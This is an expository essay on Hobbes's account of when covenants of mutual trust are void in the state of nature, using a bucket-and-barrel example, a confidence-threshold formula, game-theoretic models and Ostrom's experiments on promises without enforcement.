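# Hobbes on when covenants of mutual trust are void in the state of nature

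## Rights, contracts and covenants in Hobbes

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), an English philosopher known mainly for his political theory, held that people with no government over them live in a condition of war. Promises are precarious in that condition because nobody can make the promiser keep them. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes nevertheless explains when such promises bind, which depends largely on whether one side has already done its part. His explanation uses the terms "right", "contract" and "covenant" more narrowly than ordinary English does.

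Hobbes set out his political theory several times. He circulated *The Elements of Law* in 1640, and according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002) he meant it as a long briefing paper for royalists in parliament, not as a book for the public. Late that year he went into exile in Paris, where he stayed until 1651, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*. *De Cive* ("On the Citizen"), his first published book of political philosophy, came out in Latin in 1642. He added notes for the 1647 edition, and an English version appeared in 1651, the same year as *Leviathan*. He published a revised Latin *Leviathan* in 1668. The theory of agreements is recognisably the same throughout, though the wording changes at some points that commentators still argue over.

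### The state of nature

The state of nature is the condition of people who have no common power over them. A common power is an authority with both the right and the force to make the parties to an agreement perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes life without one as governed by "perfectly private judgment", where each person decides what is owed to whom and no one has the authority to settle disputes. Hobbes's examples were parts of America as he imagined them, countries that had fallen into civil war, and kings, who guard against one another with frontier forts, garrisons and spies. He did not believe that the whole world had ever lived like this at once.

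In the state of nature, everyone has what Hobbes calls the right of nature, the liberty to use one's own power in whatever way one judges best for preserving one's own life. Such a right is only the absence of an obligation. Suppose that Ann has a bucket and needs a barrel, while Ben has a barrel and needs a bucket. Ann does no wrong by keeping and using her bucket, but Ben has no duty to leave it alone, and if he thinks his survival may depend on it, he has a right to it too. Almost anything might be necessary for somebody's survival, and each person judges what is, so the right of nature becomes in practice a right to everything, "even to one another's body". "Ann's bucket" can therefore mean only the bucket Ann has managed to keep.

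Hobbes had several reasons for expecting conflict in the state of nature. People are roughly equal, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. When two people want something that only one of them can have, they become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, and so has reason to strike first. Hobbes thought that even people who would be content with little have this reason, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake and would in time overpower anyone who only defended himself. He added glory as a third cause of conflict, after competition and distrust, because people also fight over slights and reputation.

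A state of war does not require constant fighting. Hobbes compared war to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War in his sense is a "known disposition" to fight, and it lasts for as long as people have no assurance to the contrary. Ann and Ben could live side by side for years without exchanging a blow and still be at war. To readers who found this far-fetched, Hobbes pointed out that they locked their doors at night, and their chests even inside the house, in a country with laws and armed officers. Any agreement Ann and Ben make during a quiet spell is therefore an agreement between potential enemies.

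Hobbes's way out of the state of nature depends on what he called laws of nature, general rules that people can discover by reasoning and that forbid them to do what destroys their lives or to neglect what best preserves them. For Hobbes, a right leaves a person free to do something or not, whereas a law binds the person to one of the two. The first law is to seek peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it. The second, which follows from the first, is that people should be willing, "when others are so too", to lay down their right to all things, as far as they think this necessary for peace and their own defence. They should be content with as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves.

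The proviso about others is essential to the second law. Hobbes argued that if other people will not lay down their right, nobody has a reason to do so alone, because that would make them prey to the others. Ann therefore has no duty to give up her right to Ben's barrel while Ben keeps his right to her bucket. She ought to be willing to give up hers if he will do the same, and she judges for herself how much her safety allows her to give up. Commentators disagree about what kind of rule this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists readings of the laws of nature as precepts of prudence, as divine commands and as moral imperatives of some other sort.

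### Laying down a right

To lay down a right is to give up the liberty of hindering someone else. A person renounces a right if he does not care who benefits, and transfers it if he means to benefit a particular person. Neither act gives the other person a new right, since in the state of nature he already had a right to everything. When Ann transfers the bucket to Ben, she only gets out of his way. In *De Cive*, Hobbes illustrated this with the sale of a farm, in which the seller loses his own right to the farm but everyone else's right stays as it was. If a third person, Carol, also wants the bucket, Ann's transfer does nothing to stop her.

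A transfer needs a sufficient sign of the giver's will. The sign is usually words, actions or both, but Hobbes allowed that silence or refraining from an action can serve if it shows the giver's intention plainly enough. The recipient must also accept the transfer. If Ben refuses the bucket, Ann keeps her right to it, because her reason for giving it up applied only to him.

However, Hobbes held that there are some rights no one can transfer by any sign. He reasoned that people act voluntarily to gain some good for themselves, and that nobody could gain anything by giving up the right to resist a violent attack on their life. Anyone whose words seem to give up this right cannot have meant to do so, and must not have known how others would interpret those words.

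Once Ann has transferred her right to the bucket, she is obliged not to hinder Ben from taking it. If she hindered him, she would be acting without right, which is what Hobbes meant by injury or injustice. He compared it to absurdity in a debate, because the unjust person voluntarily undoes what he voluntarily did, much as a debater might contradict what he maintained at the start.

Scholars dispute why, for Hobbes, people ought to keep their covenants. A. E. Taylor, in *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes*, found in Hobbes "a very strict deontology", a theory on which breaking one's word is wrong in itself rather than because of its consequences. *Liberty and contractual obligation in Hobbes* (Eggers 2009) argues against later versions of that reading. Eggers argues that, for Hobbes, being under a contractual obligation just means having given up a right, so having given it up cannot also be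 the reason to comply. Eggers finds that reason in the third law of nature, which requires people to perform their covenants. Hobbes defended this law as useful because without it covenants are empty words and the war goes on. He also wrote in *Leviathan* that the bonds of words get their strength from fear of some evil consequence of breaking them, though Eggers concedes that this may concern what makes people comply rather than why they should.

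The point about definition looks correct, but it does not by itself show that the obligation rests on prudence. A follower of Taylor could accept it and reply that the duty to respect a transfer needs no further ground. Either way, the obligation begins when the right is transferred, so whether a promise obliges depends on whether it transfers a right.

### Contracts, gifts and promises

Hobbes defines a contract as a mutual transfer of rights. Transferring the right to a thing is distinct from handing over the thing itself, and the two may happen at different times. In *De Cive*, Hobbes sorts contracts by when the parties perform.

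Ann and Ben may swap the bucket for the barrel on the spot. Neither then has to trust the other, and the contract is finished as soon as they make the exchange.

Alternatively, Ann may hand over the bucket on Monday and accept Ben's promise to bring the barrel on Friday. Ann is then the first performer and Ben the second. Ben's promise is a covenant, which is a promise by a party whom the other trusts to perform later. A contract that contains such a promise is also called a covenant.

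Ann and Ben may instead agree on Monday that Ann will bring the bucket on Wednesday and Ben the barrel on Friday. Neither has done anything yet and each is trusting the other, so this is a covenant of mutual trust. This completes the list of possible cases, since either nobody gives credit, one party does, or both do. But a single agreement can change from one kind to another. Once Ann delivers the bucket on Wednesday, only Ben still owes anything, and he is in the same position as if she had delivered it at the outset.

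Hobbes called a one-way transfer a free gift. The giver may hope for friendship, a reputation for charity or a reward in heaven, but has no contract for anything in return. If Ann simply gives Ben the bucket, he owes her gratitude, which Hobbes made the subject of a separate law of nature, but he does not owe her a barrel.

The tense of the verb matters in gifts. If Ann says "I will give you the bucket tomorrow", her words are a sign that she has not given it yet. She keeps the right to it and does Ben no injustice if she changes her mind overnight. This is a bare promise, which concerns the future and has nothing given or promised in return. If she says instead "I give you the bucket, to be delivered tomorrow", she has given up tomorrow's right today, and keeping the bucket would wrong him. In *De Cive* Hobbes defended the distinction by appealing to the speaker's intentions. He thought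 that people who get nothing in return do not show, by future words alone, that they want to be bound by them, and that it would be unreasonable to hold people who are easily moved to kindness to every expression of a passing affection. The promiser keeps time to reconsider, just as the other person may cease to deserve the gift. Someone who promises often and seldom gives is guilty of levity and deserves the name Doson, a Greek nickname for a man who is always about to give.

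Words about the future can transfer a right if other signs show that the speaker intends to transfer it. A man who offers a prize to the winner of a race speaks of the future and asks for nothing in exchange, yet Hobbes held that the right to the prize passes to the winner. He reasoned that if the man did not want his words taken that way, he should not have let the runners race.

Contracts supply a sign of this sort. Ben's "I will bring the barrel on Friday" has the same grammar as Ann's bare promise, but he says it to get the bucket, and he gets it. Hobbes argued that Ben must have been content for Ann to rely on his words, or she would not have performed first. *The Elements of Law* gives a different explanation, that a person who promises a gift is still deliberating while a person who covenants has stopped. Eggers fairly objects that either person's will can change before the day comes.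 The argument from Ann's reliance avoids this objection because it rests on what Ben allowed her to do, not on the state of his will. But it applies only once Ben has the bucket. Before Wednesday each party has received only words, and the only ground left for saying that a right has passed is Hobbes's more general claim that every contract is a mutual exchange of rights.

### How a covenant ends, and the two rules

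A covenant ends by performance or forgiveness. Ben can bring the barrel, or Ann can let him off. Hobbes held that in forgiving Ben, Ann returns the right he had transferred to her. Ben cannot excuse himself or be excused by Carol, because he owes the performance to Ann. If neither Ann nor Ben has yet performed, each owes something to the other, and a full release takes the consent of both. If the barrel burns by accident on Thursday, Ben still owes its value or, if he cannot manage that, an honest effort to do as much as he can.

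Hobbes held that fear of the other side defaulting can make a covenant void, depending on how far the parties have got in carrying it out. He treated this fear separately from performance and forgiveness.

Hobbes holds that in the state of nature, a covenant of mutual trust that neither party has yet performed is void "upon any reasonable suspicion". In *De Cive* he wrote of a "just suspicion" arising in either party. Such a covenant is not void under a common power that can compel both parties. If one party has already performed, the other's promise is binding. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to trade her bucket for his barrel. Before either hands anything over, a reasonable suspicion on either side is enough to void the agreement. Once Ann has given Ben the bucket, he owes her the barrel.

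## Covenants that neither side has yet performed

Hobbes gave his reasons for voiding such a covenant in a few sentences of chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, which Standard Ebooks' *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* prints in modern spelling. The reasons concern the first performer, in this case Ann, who is to bring her bucket two days before Ben has to do anything. Put in order, the argument is as follows:

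1. Words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice, anger and other passions unless people also fear some coercive power.
2. The state of nature contains no such power.
3. The first performer therefore has no assurance that the other party will perform afterwards.
4. So whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy".
5. Nobody can give up the right to defend his life and his means of living.
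6. So nobody has to perform first once he has reasonable grounds to suspect the other party.

Hobbes's claim about words allows that some people keep promises even when breaking them would benefit them. Later in the same chapter he named two things that can strengthen a person's word: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in appearing not to need to break it. He thought such pride too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure, who he believed were most of mankind. Ben may have this pride, but Ann cannot presume that he does.

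Ann must then rely on Ben's fear, and Hobbes considered whether Ben might fear something other than a government. Ben might fear God, and Hobbes thought that two people with no ruler over them could do nothing more to secure a promise than make each other swear by the God each fears. But he also thought that people commonly fear one another more than they fear invisible spirits. Ben might instead fear Ann, if she were plainly the stronger, but Hobbes argued that in the state of nature nobody can tell who is stronger until they have fought. Ben might also fear what the neighbours will do when they hear that he cheats. This fear matters most to a person who has already received his benefit, and Hobbes left it to the next chapter.

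Hobbes held that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, whereas a covenant of mutual trust becomes void upon suspicion. A plausible reason for the difference is that keeping a covenant of mutual trust can protect a person or expose him, depending on what the other side is going to do. If two enemies agree to disarm in turn, the one who goes first stands to gain as long as he can expect the other to follow. Once he has grounds to expect the opposite, disarming is surrender, and on Hobbes's principles nobody's words can mean that he has promised to surrender his life for nothing. Hobbes did not spell out this explanation, and it leaves a difficulty. There is no coercive power from the day the parties make their agreement, so his premises may seem to void every such covenant at once. Commentators disagree about whether they do.

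### What a common power changes

Hobbes reached the opposite conclusion about covenants made under a common power. Where a government can constrain people who would otherwise break faith, he held, Ann's fear is no longer reasonable, so she has to go first. Her obligation comes from a change in Ben's situation. He now has something to fear from the government if he keeps both the bucket and the barrel, though neither person's character has changed and words are as weak as before.

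Under a common power, a court can also judge whether one party's fear of the other is reasonable. In the state of nature people are "judges of the justness of their own fears", so no one can overrule Ann if she decides that Ben looks untrustworthy.

Hobbes noted that his own countrymen locked their chests, so he cannot have believed that governments make default impossible. He must have thought that the remaining risk is too small, or default too easily remedied, to excuse the party who is due to perform first. This depends on the government enforcing covenants effectively, and Hobbes did specify a power with force "sufficient to compel performance".

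### Small stakes and the right of self-defence

Hobbes stated the rule for all covenants of mutual trust, but his argument fits some better than others. Suppose two neighbouring princes agree to pull down their frontier forts, one in the spring and the other in the summer. The argument fits this case exactly, because the prince who goes first may lose his country. It fits Ann's case badly, because if Ben cheats her she is only short of a bucket, and it seems strained to say that she has betrayed herself to her enemy or that anyone has asked her to abandon the defence of her life.

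One reply on Hobbes's behalf is that the phrase "means of living" covers more than life itself. Ann may need the bucket to fetch water, and since almost anything may help someone survive a war, giving it up makes her a little weaker and Ben a little stronger. But if parting with a bucket counts as giving up the means of living, so does parting with a barrel. Ben could then plead self-defence to keep the barrel on Friday after receiving the bucket on Wednesday, yet Hobbes held that he is bound to hand it over.

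A better reply, which doesn't rely on self-defence, is that Ann loses her reason for promising the bucket if she learns that the barrel is not coming. Hobbes thought that everyone who transfers a right does so for some good to themselves, and Ann promised the bucket to get the barrel. She has also received nothing that would make it unfair for her to back out. By contrast, the prisoner of war in Hobbes's example must pay his promised ransom once he is released, even though he would rather not, because he already has his life in return.

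This argument still holds when nobody's safety is at risk, but it supports a weaker rule than the one Hobbes stated. If Ann doubts Ben only slightly, the barrel will probably arrive, so she still has her reason for promising. She loses that reason only when her doubt is large enough that the exchange is not worth the risk. How large it has to be depends on what she stands to gain and lose.

### How confident the first performer has to be

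Let *b* be what Ann gains if both of them perform, and *c* what she loses if she performs and Ben does not. If she stays at home she neither gains nor loses. Let *p* be the probability, as she judges it, that Ben will perform after she has. Performing first is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* to her on average, which is more than zero only if

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, which is how likely the other party must be to perform for performing first to be worth the risk. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 40, it is 40/50, or 0.8. Ann should go first if she thinks Ben is more than 80 per cent likely to deliver. Otherwise, she should keep her bucket.

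| What Ann or the prince risks | Gain *b* | Loss *c* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bucket that is easy to replace | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| A bucket that is hard to replace | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| A frontier fort | 10 | 990 | 0.99 |

The formula fits much of what Hobbes wrote, although he did not reason with probabilities. As the loss grows, the threshold approaches 1, so a person whose life depends on the outcome has reason to stop at almost any doubt, which is close to Hobbes's "any reasonable suspicion". With the cheap bucket, Ann can have good reason to take the chance even if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to cheat her.

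In the formula, a common power also helps Ann in two ways. It raises *p* by punishing defaulters and lowers *c* by making them pay compensation. If a court could reduce her loss from 40 to 5, she would need a confidence of only one third. A court that reliably recovers half her loss may help her more than one that makes cheats pay in full but catches few of them.

Refusing to perform first may also leave a person worse off. If the princes keep their forts, they remain in a condition that Hobbes described as miserable and dangerous. Suppose that remaining in it is a loss of *w* to the first performer. He should then perform if *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than −*w*, and the threshold for *p* falls to (*c* − *w*)/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 10, *c* = 40 and *w* = 10, it is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The worse the state of nature is, the greater the risks a person should run to get out of it, so Hobbes's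 account of how bad it is weakens his case for refusing to go first. He still has a case, because being conquered is worse than being afraid of conquest.

The calculation shows only whether performing is prudent, and a covenant might bind a person to an imprudent act, as the ransom covenant does. The threshold is relevant to whether Ann is bound only if we accept Hobbes's view that she promised for her own good and that nobody else is entitled to judge her danger.

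### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

So far *p* has simply been Ann's estimate. It ought to depend on what Ben would gain by cheating, and commentators have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to work out how. They have mostly argued over two games. In the tables below, each cell gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second, and higher payoffs are better for the person who gets them.

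**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Ben performs | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann performs** | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| **Ann does not** | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

**Assurance game**

| | Ben performs | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann performs** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **Ann does not** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

The games differ only in the payoff to a person who keeps his own goods and receives the other's, which is 6 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the assurance game. In both games, both people do better if both perform than if both refuse.

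Suppose first that Ann and Ben have to act at the same moment, each without seeing what the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, refusing gets Ann 6 instead of 4 if Ben performs, and 0 instead of −2 if he does not. She does better to refuse even if she is certain that Ben will perform, so trust cannot save the agreement if the game is played only once. In the assurance game, her best choice depends on his. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) describes rational self-interest in this game as pulling in both directions, since performing may bring the best outcome or the worst. If *p* is the probability that Ben performs, performing is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) to Ann and refusing is worth 3*p*, so performing is better only when *p* is above 2/3. Two people who would both much rather trade, and who have no wish to cheat, will still fail to trade if each thinks the other's probability of performing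 is below 2/3.

The figures for the assurance game and the threshold of 2/3 come from *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler 2009). John Rawls, Brian Barry and David Gauthier had read the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma played once, and Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton as one played repeatedly. Moehler based his case for the assurance game on Hobbes's distinction between the second law of nature, on laying down rights, and the third, on performing covenants. Someone who is willing to lay down his right if others do, as the second law requires, prefers mutual restraint to taking advantage of a neighbour who has disarmed (4 over 3). He holds back because he doubts that the others will lay down theirs. Hampton thought that people in the state of nature fail to cooperate because they are too short-sighted to see the long-term benefit. Moehler replied,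 on the same grounds, that far-sighted people who saw the benefit would still refuse for lack of assurance.

The reading fits Hobbes's words "no assurance" better than it fits his remarks on avarice. If Ben prefers 4 to 3, he has no temptation for words to restrain, and Ann only needs to learn his preferences. But if Ben's avarice needs a coercive power to hold it in check, he is in a prisoner's dilemma.

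A covenant between Ann and Ben is usually a sequential game, because Ben sees whether the bucket has arrived before he decides whether to deliver the barrel. In an assurance game, as Moehler notes, the second performer does best to cooperate if the first has cooperated. So if Ann knows Ben's payoffs, she can work out on Tuesday that he will deliver on Friday, and she has nothing to fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, she can work out that he will keep the barrel. Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, recalls David Hume's version of this, in which two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return for hers, so she gives none, and both lose their harvests.

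Vanderschraaf models the choice as a game in which each party may perform, double-cross the other, or "boycott" the other by refusing to enter the covenant. Once they have exchanged promises, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If double-crossing each other would leave both worse off than staying apart, both boycott in the only equilibrium of the one-off game, meaning the only pair of choices that neither can improve on alone. On this model, distrust would usually keep people from making agreements, and broken agreements would be rare.

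If Ann knew which game she was in, suspicion would hardly affect her choice. She would go ahead in an assurance game and stay at home in a prisoner's dilemma. Her suspicion makes sense if she does not know, and she may well be unable to tell whether Ben is one of Hobbes's modest people or one of those who enjoy conquest. Then *p* is the probability that he is modest. With the payoffs above, she gains 4 if he is and loses 2 if he is not, so her threshold is 2/6, or one third. This is lower than the 2/3 of the simultaneous game, where she could refuse and still have a chance of receiving the barrel for nothing.

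Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, comes to a similar view from the other direction. He objects to treating the state of nature as one large game that everyone plays all the time, and agrees with Graham Dodds and David Shoemaker that it contains situations with different structures. Some are prisoner's dilemmas and some are assurance games. Eggers adds that others are fights over things that cannot be shared, where there is no cooperative outcome. He also thinks commentators have spent too long on covenants, because Hobbes derives the state of war from competition and pre-emptive attack, and that derivation would stand even if covenants fared better than Hobbes supposed. Given such a war, Eggers expects most people to doubt their partners and to avoid covenants or back out when their turn comes. He expects them to become warier each time someone who performed first is betrayed,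 so that the few agreements become fewer.

This seems the most faithful account of Hobbes, although it needs more than one payoff table. It also affects what could rescue a covenant. People in an assurance game need information about each other, which an inspection or a frank conversation might supply. In a prisoner's dilemma, such information will not help unless someone changes the payoffs, as a common power does. In Moehler's example, a person expects 6 from cheating undetected and −2 from being caught, since the sovereign will take her life. If she puts the chance of detection at 3/8, cheating is worth 3 to her on average, less than the 4 she would get by cooperating, and her prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. Any chance of detection above one quarter makes cheating worth less than cooperating.

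### Experiments on promises without enforcement

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Whether words are as weak as he supposed is partly a question of fact. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and two economists, Walker and Gardner, tested this by comparing experimental groups that could talk, groups that could punish, and groups that could do both.

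Eight people took part in each session. Each round, every participant received 10 tokens, or 25 in some sessions, and divided them between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared pool that worked like a fishing ground. Up to a point, adding tokens to the pool raised the group's earnings, but beyond it each further token reduced the return on everyone's. Participants shared the proceeds in proportion to what they had put in. According to Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, the group would earn most with 36 tokens in the pool, while self-interested players should put in 8 each, or 64 in total. An individual can therefore profit by exceeding any agreed limit, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Game theory predicts that talk will make no difference, since nobody enforces promises.

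*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarises the results of the whole series. With no talk and no fines, groups with 10 tokens earned 37 per cent of the possible maximum and groups with 25 tokens earned slightly less than nothing. In the sessions with talk, participants played ten rounds in silence, then talked face to face before each later round. They decided privately and learned only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had broken the agreement but not who. Groups with 10 tokens now earned close to 100 per cent of the maximum. On 19 of 368 occasions, or about 5 per cent, participants put in more than they had agreed. With 25 tokens, where a cheat could gain more, the rate was 13 per cent.

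In the sessions with fines, a participant could pay 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from someone else. Participants punished far more than theory predicts. They mostly fined those who had overused the pool, though a few who had been fined seem to have retaliated against the people they suspected. In a last design, experienced players met to decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. The table gives the results for groups with 25 tokens.

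| What the group could do | Share of maximum earnings | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 62% | |
| Fine, without talking | 39% | no net gain |
| Talk once, then fine | 85% | 69% |
| Choose its own fines (groups that did so) | 93% | 90% |

Talk was much more effective than Hobbes would lead one to expect, and fines without talk were less effective. After costs, a single discussion followed by fines came out only seven points ahead of repeated talk. The results for self-chosen fines look the most impressive but are the hardest to interpret, because only four of the six groups adopted fines. The two that did not earned 56 per cent and broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time. Groups that can agree on a system of fines may be groups whose members already get on well, in which case the fines explain only part of their success.

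Later work supports the finding about talk. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, and face-to-face discussion by 1.21. The largest analysis, *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), covers six decades of experiments with nearly 230,000 participants. The experiments were prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which people decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Of the nine features examined, communication and sanctions raised cooperation the most.

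The effect is smaller in this larger collection. Based on the coefficients in *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, if half of all choices in a game were cooperative without communication or sanctions, communication would raise the share to about 63 per cent and sanctions to about 61 per cent. These estimates come from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. The supplement also reports that communication helped more where the players' interests conflicted more sharply. This is awkward for Hobbes, who thought people's words least reliable where they have most to gain by breaking them.

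The evidence on fines is less consistent. Jin and colleagues left out games with nonlinear payoffs, such as Ostrom's shared pool. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested a nonlinear game and found that letting participants punish one another did not increase cooperation, while letting them talk was more effective. Punishment seems to do little good until people agree on what counts as an offence.

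### What laboratory stakes can show

Most participants in these experiments kept their promises even when they would have gained by breaking them, which refutes the claim, sometimes attributed to Hobbes, that nobody keeps a promise without fear of force. But Hobbes claimed only that the first performer cannot count on the other party to perform, and a minority of promise-breakers is enough to make that true if the possible loss is large. Suppose Ann meets someone who keeps his word 95 per cent of the time. If she would lose four times what she hopes to gain when betrayed, her threshold is 0.8 and she should go first. If she would lose twenty times the gain, her threshold is just over 0.95 and she should not. Agreements among many people are more fragile. If each of the seven others in one of Ostrom's groups had an independent 5 per cent chance of defaulting, there would be about a 70 per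 cent chance that all seven complied. If each had a 13 per cent chance of defaulting, that would fall to 38 per cent. One cheat does limited harm in a fishery but may be enough to defeat a disarmament pact.

The experiments also did not take place in a state of nature. Participants could not attack one another, and they all left under the protection of the same laws. Even when group members fined one another without an outside authority, the experimenters deducted the money. A fined participant could not refuse to pay or retaliate with anything worse than another fine. In Hobbes's terms, the laboratory was a common power, although it did not enforce the promises.

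Letting participants talk before every round also tests more than words alone, because they can use the talk to punish. When participants saw that the total was too high, they berated the unknown offender in front of the whole group, and Ostrom reports that this was often enough to bring offenders back into line. A scolding from seven people is a mild form of the evil consequence that, for Hobbes, gives words their strength. It is unclear whether a scolding would restrain someone who stood to gain a farm.

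The small sums of money involved are not enough reason to dismiss the results. Jin and colleagues found no association between cooperation and whether participants were paid according to their results. Some evidence also comes from people with more at stake in their ordinary lives. Ostrom's Nobel lecture describes an experiment by Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues in ten Colombian villages, in which people who depended on local forests decided how much time to spend harvesting. In five villages they could talk to one another. In the other five, the experimenters imposed the best rule for the group, inspected each person with a probability of 1 in 16, and fined anyone found breaking it. The villagers who could talk harvested less than those under the rule. Hobbes could answer that such weak inspection is hardly a force sufficient to compel performance, but the villagers who could talk had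 no enforcement at all.

Ostrom and her colleagues also studied real fisheries and irrigation systems. Wherever users had organised themselves successfully, they watched one another and punished those who broke the rules. Hobbes was therefore right that people seldom rely on words alone for long, though he underestimated how often they can arrange punishments without a sovereign. However, these fishers and farmers lived in states, where a neighbour who cheated them could take their fish or water but could not lawfully kill them. Experimenters cannot put participants' lives at risk to see whether promises still hold, so the experiments do not test the case in which Hobbes's argument is strongest.

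## What counts as reasonable suspicion

Every covenant in the state of nature carries some risk of default. If any doubt could void a covenant, Ann could back out of the bucket trade whenever she liked, just by reminding herself that people cheat. Hobbes later ruled this out by considering when the cause of the doubt arose, but the earliest version of his theory has no such test.

In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), Hobbes wrote that covenants of mutual trust between people whom nobody can compel are "of none effect". His reason was that people are generally disposed to take advantage of everything for their own benefit, and he did not require any particular event to set off the fear of non-performance. In *De Cive* (1642), such covenants fail only if a just suspicion arises in one of the parties. In a note on the word "arise", added in 1647, Hobbes explained that a fear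 is just only if it has some new cause, either something the other party has done or some other token that he does not mean to perform. Hobbes moved this requirement into the main text in *Leviathan*, where the cause must come after the covenant, as "some new fact, or other sign of the will not to perform".

### The new-cause rule

Hobbes defended the new-cause rule by arguing that whatever did not stop a person from promising should not excuse him from performing. Suppose Ann promised Ben the bucket on Monday, knowing that he had once cheated a miller and that no court would help her if he cheated again. On Tuesday night she thought about the miller and began to dread the exchange. She still has to bring the bucket on Wednesday, because her dread comes from something she already knew when she promised.

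Hobbes rejected the view that nobody has to keep faith with heretics or habitual promise-breakers. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* he argued that if a man's fault is enough to release us from a covenant with him, it should have been enough to keep us from making it. He argued more sharply in *De Cive* that anyone who makes a contract thereby treats contracting as worth doing. Someone who contracts while thinking he will owe the other party nothing therefore regards the contract as both pointless and not pointless. Hobbes concluded that we must either keep faith with people or refuse to bargain with them.

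Hobbes applied the same rule to treaties. A weak prince may sign a bad peace because he fears a stronger neighbour. Hobbes held that covenants made from fear are binding in the state of nature, so the prince may go back to war only on "some new and just cause of fear". The neighbour's strength is not such a cause, since it is the reason the prince signed, but a new army on the border might be.

The rule is less clear about old facts that come to light late. Suppose Ben cheated the miller years ago, but Ann first hears of it after she and Ben make their covenant. If the cause of suspicion must itself arise after the covenant, the cheating cannot count. Hobbes's reason for the rule, at least as he gave it in *De Cive*, leaves more room for counting it. He excluded any cause that "was not sufficient" to keep a person from contracting, and Ann could not have judged the cheating insufficient before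 she knew about it. It seems best to treat her discovery as the new fact, though this gives a person who regrets a bargain some reason to search the other party's past.

### Who judges the fear

Hobbes left the judgment to the person who is afraid. His argument in *The Elements of Law* begins by supposing the opposite, that it is against reason for Ann to judge her own danger. Someone else, say Ben, must then judge it. But whatever entitles Ben to judge matters that concern Ann also entitles Ann to judge matters that concern Ben. She may therefore judge whether his verdict benefits her, which makes her the judge of her own danger after all. The argument relies on natural equality, since it would fail if Ben had authority that Ann lacked. Hobbes then applied it to covenants, writing that "he that doubteth, shall be judge himself" of whether the other party is likely to perform.

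If Ann decides whether her fear is reasonable and nobody can overrule her, the word "reasonable" seems to add nothing, and any fear she sincerely feels might pass. Several passages favour that reading. Hobbes wrote in a note to *De Cive* that what is just in the state of nature depends on the "counsel and conscience" of the person who acts, not on the action. In another note he allowed that a person may offend against the laws of nature by claiming that something is necessary for his preservation when he does not confidently believe it. On this reading, Ann does wrong if she invents a fear because Carol has offered her a better barrel, but an honest fear always excuses her. The Latin *Leviathan* of 1668 also omits "reasonable", so that any suspicion about performance voids the covenant.

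Hobbes's note on right reason, also in *De Cive*, supports a stricter reading. He used the term for each person's own reasoning, not for an infallible faculty. He called this reasoning "peculiar", meaning that it belongs to one person, because without a government people can tell right reason from false only by comparing it with their own. It is also "true" if it draws its conclusions from true principles, properly put together. Hobbes added that people break the laws of nature through false reasoning, when they fail to see what they must do for others to preserve themselves. So a person can be sincere and still reason badly about danger. If Ben sharpens his axe every October, and Ann takes this October's sharpening as proof that he means to rob her, she has made this kind of mistake.

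The stricter reading better describes what the rule requires. A sincere fear can fail the new-cause rule, as Ann's does on Tuesday night. Hobbes also called people "judges of the justness of their own fears", which implies that some fears are unjust, since otherwise there would be nothing to judge. A person can judge her own fear wrongly, but Hobbes denied that anyone else in the state of nature has the authority to correct her.

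Ann's authority does not bind Ben. He is also entitled to conclude that her fear is foolish and that she has broken her covenant, so each can honestly believe that the other is in the wrong. Hobbes expected such disputes to lead to fighting. As remedies, the laws of nature in *De Cive* require people who disagree about a question of right to submit it to an arbiter, and forbid anyone to be the judge in his own cause. Ann arguably ought to let an impartial neighbour hear both sides. But the parties submit to an arbiter by promising each other to accept his decision. That promise is another covenant of mutual trust, and either of them may come to suspect that the other will break it. Only a power able to coerce both would, as Hobbes put it in 1640, "deprive them of their private judgments" on the point.

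Ann can at least check her own reasoning by imagining herself in Ben's place. Hobbes recommended this test to anyone unsure whether an action is lawful, because the passions that had favored the action would then weigh against it. If Ann would think it absurd for Ben to back out because she had sharpened an axe, she should distrust her own fear when he sharpens his.

### Suspicion as a change in confidence

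The new-cause rule makes sense in terms of probability. When Ann agrees to the trade, her confidence in Ben already reflects everything she knows about him. If she lowers it on Tuesday because of the miller, she is counting the same evidence twice. She needs evidence she did not have before to justify lowering it.

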